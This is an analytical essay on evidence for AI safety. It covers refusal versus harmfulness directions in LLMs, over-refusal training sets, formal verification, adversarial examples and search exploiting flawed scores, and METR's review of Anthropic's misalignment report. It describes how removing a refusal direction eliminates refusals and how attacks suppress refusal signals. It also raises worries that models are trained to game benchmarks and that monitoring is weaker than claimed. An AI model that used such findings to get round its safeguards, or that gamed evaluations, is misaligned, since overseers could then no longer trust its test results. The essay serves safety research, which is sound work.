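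In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate directions, or patterns, in their internal activity. In one task, they asked models whether an instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so "No", which often begins a refusal, meant that the instruction was harmless. Adding the harmfulness pattern to a model's activity tended to make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal pattern tended to produce refusals without reversing the judgement about harm. They also found that a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

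This separation weakens resistance to attack as evidence of whether a chatbot represents a request as harmful. A chatbot that gives in may still represent the request as harmful, and one that holds out may be refusing for some other reason. *HARC* (2026) also finds two separable directions, and that successful attacks suppress both before the model begins its answer. It proposes further training that ties the two together.

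Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested how much of a model's understanding of a request drives refusal. The experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests on Olmo-3, copying part of the model's internal activity from one request to its twin and measuring how much of the response changed. The copied part came from a small set of directions that represent moral content, and each step copied a larger share. The effect on the model's moral judgements grew with each step, up to about two thirds of the full effect. The effect on refusal levelled off after a single direction, which represents harm. About three quarters of what caused refusals lay outside the moral directions.

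This is less damning than the paper's title suggests, because designers mostly want refusals to depend on harm, and some of this model's refusals evidently do. The other three quarters are more worrying. They could depend on another representation of harm or on surface wording, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and left moral judgement almost unchanged (0.73 against 0.75), so the model can stop refusing while keeping most of its moral knowledge.

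The pattern also varied between models. Refusals in Llama 3.1 depended on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5 was unclear. GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, responded to harm, but its reasoning could change whether it refused.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a training set for teaching models not to refuse harmless requests. It covers 18 types of harmless prompt that sound dangerous, including figurative language, satire, historical discussion and violent verbs applied to inanimate targets. Training on these probably makes a better chatbot, but it also makes a good score on similar prompts weaker evidence that the chatbot responds to harm, since it may have learned 18 kinds of exception. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has the same worry about alignment benchmarks generally, and writes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training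 simply taught its models to game them.

Even if a model refused exactly the harmful requests under every attack, this would not prove the argument's conclusion, because a system's objective also governs what it does with the requests it accepts.

### Proof of safety

A proof covers infinitely many cases at once, so it might seem to avoid the problems of testing. Here the argument needs four premises:

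1. Someone has proved that the system satisfies a specification in a mathematical model of the world.
2. The model is accurate in every respect that bears on safety.
3. The specification rules out everything unsafe.
4. The system that people run is the one the proof describes.
5. Therefore the system is safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) come close to this in *Provably Safe Systems*, where they say the only path to guaranteed safe control of highly general AI is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) are more guarded in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the best-known proposal. They combine a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof can also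 take the form of a limit on the probability of a violation.

The robustness certificates discussed earlier are a small version of this scheme, with a ball of perturbed images as the world model and an unchanged answer as the specification. For the handwritten digits that people relabelled, the proof of the certified network's robustness was sound, but the specification was wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues propose specifying effects in the world, which is closer to what people care about but much harder to write down.

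Critics think that this is where most of the difficulty lies. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs concern models, and that many of the most serious threats involve things too complex to model with the necessary precision, such as human bodies and societies. A simple bound shows why this matters. Let p be the proved limit on the probability of a violation if the world model is right, q the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, and r the probability that the specification permits something harmful. If the system is otherwise built as described, then

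P(harm) ≤ p + q + r

If p is one in a million, q is 2% and r is 3%, the bound is just over 5%. A proof a thousand times stronger or a better automatic theorem prover would still leave it at about 5%. Only more work on the world model or the specification can lower it much.

Supporters have a good reply about the world model, which is that it need not be exact. A verifier can work with a whole set of models, 𝓜, and prove a limit for the worst of them:

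max over m in 𝓜 of Pₘ(violation) ≤ p

The guarantee then holds if the real world behaves like any member of the set. For a delivery drone, the set might include every wind pattern up to a certain speed. In 2024 Dalrymple was looking for researchers to develop formal languages for this kind of "imprecise" probability.

But the wider the range of winds the verifier allows for, the fewer flights it can approve, until the only provably safe plan is to stay on the ground. A drone that never takes off satisfies a specification that only forbids collisions, so the specification also has to require some useful work.

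Another reply is that every safety argument relies on assumptions about how the world works and what counts as harm. Someone who trusts a chatbot because it passed its tests also assumes that the tests resemble its use and that the graders noticed what was harmful. A written world model at least lets other people check it for mistakes. This seems right, and it makes the proposal attractive for systems such as drones or power grids, where engineers already have good models and can list most of the accidents they want to avoid. The proposal helps much less with a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a precise enough model of how its advice will affect them to prove anything important.

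### From adversarial examples to wrong goals

The third argument runs in the opposite direction, from fragility to a lack of alignment:

1. A change that people would ignore alters the model's answer.
2. A model that had learned what its designers wanted would not respond to such a change.
3. Therefore the model has learned something else.
4. A powerful system that acts on what it has learned will bring about things its designers don't want.

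Versions of this argument have been part of the alignment debate for years. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, named two critical points on which he disagreed with Paul Christiano, who was more optimistic about training AI systems to be safe. One was how hard it is to make machine learning robust. Alignment researchers returned to the question online in 2024, after Gaziv and colleagues showed that perturbations made with a robust network also change what people see. Optimists took this as a sign that better training could remove the odd, inhuman parts of a network's categories. Pessimists replied that adversarial training had only taught the network to give less weight to certain features, and that people would find other failures.

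The optimists could also point to scale. ViT-22B, a very large vision model from 2023, relied on shape in 87% of pictures with conflicting shape and texture, compared with 96% for people. Earlier networks relied on texture much more. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from size and how much from researchers trying to improve this measure. The model was also still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

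The second premise is the weakest in the argument. The toy networks with features in superposition had no wrong features to learn and were still easy to fool. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) give another example in *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point came from. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, roughly the right shape, but along most of its axes it lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. An adversary could therefore find points on the spheres themselves that the network misclassified.

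No spurious feature was involved in these errors. The network had learned almost the right rule, imprecisely. (As a test result, 10 million correct answers in a row would impress anyone, which is a further warning about the argument from testing.)

The argument has better support for ordinary image classifiers, because Ilyas and colleagues showed, with a mislabelled training set, that networks use predictive features people can't see. Some alignment researchers count this as strong evidence that adversarial examples mostly reflect such features. They note that Nakkiran, who made perturbations that exploit no predictive feature, had to require that the perturbations not fool other networks. Without that requirement, attacks usually fool other networks too. The same researchers worry about interpretability methods that depend on human intuition, because people may never find a natural description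 of what a network with such features is doing.

Even if a network has learned the wrong features, concluding that it has the wrong goal requires further support. One could object that adversarial examples reveal a lack of capability instead. For example, a hospital robot might bring the wrong medicine because a sticker made it misread the label. If it brings the right medicine once someone corrects the reading, its goal was fine and its perception was at fault. A robot that read the label correctly and still brought the wrong medicine might have the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues drew the same distinction for game-playing agents.

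The objection works for a classifier that only supplies information, but not when the fragile network defines the goal, for example by scoring plans so that another program can choose the best one. An error in the scores is then an error about what to pursue, and a search for high scores will tend to find it. If the network overrates one harmful plan in a million so badly that it outscores every good plan, then the more plans the search considers, the more likely it is to end with a harmful one.

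| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% |

The accuracy of the scores is the same in every row. In a test on random plans, this network would look almost perfect.

One reply is that today's models often produce good results without such a search. An image generator draws a convincing face, including details such as nostrils, by producing something similar to the faces it learned from. But this works because it has seen many faces. A program that learned a video game from a million random attempts, none of which got past the first boss, would have no data on what a winning attempt looks like. A request for a plan far better than any in the training data poses the same difficulty, whether the program searches for the plan or samples it.

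Adversarial training would be the obvious way to repair a network that scores plans. For images, the trainer can usually assume that a small perturbation leaves the label unchanged. Plans have no comparable measure of distance, since adding one word can make a harmless plan dangerous. Trainers would have to ask people to judge the altered plans, which is slow and error-prone. Perturbations changed people's answers in an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, which is a reason to doubt that human judgement would remain reliable under a determined search for plans that people misjudge.

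The argument as stated therefore fails, but a narrower version holds. If a system optimises against a learned score, its designers should expect it to find the score's errors unless they have reason to think it can't reach them.

### How METR weighed the evidence

Real assessments combine several arguments. Anthropic's August 2026 report, for example, makes eight claims on misalignment. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that Anthropic doesn't know about. Another is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Others concern how well Anthropic could limit the harm if misalignment were present anyway.

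Anthropic gives four grounds for the "very unlikely" claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Separately, these support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent they are. If the four were independent and each cut the odds of misalignment to a third, together they would cut the odds to 1/81 of their starting value. If all four would miss the same kind of misalignment, together they are little better as evidence against that kind than one of them alone.

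METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

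The review was itself fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted parts of the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed it. As Cotra complains, companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly check, so a reader has to rely largely on METR's judgement of material that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

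The argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on either hidden premise about objectives, because if a model cannot cause a catastrophe, it doesn't matter whether the tests would have revealed a wrong goal. The argument does depend on evidence that testers have seen the model's full abilities, and it gets weaker with each more capable model. Two weeks later, with much more private information from Anthropic, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.
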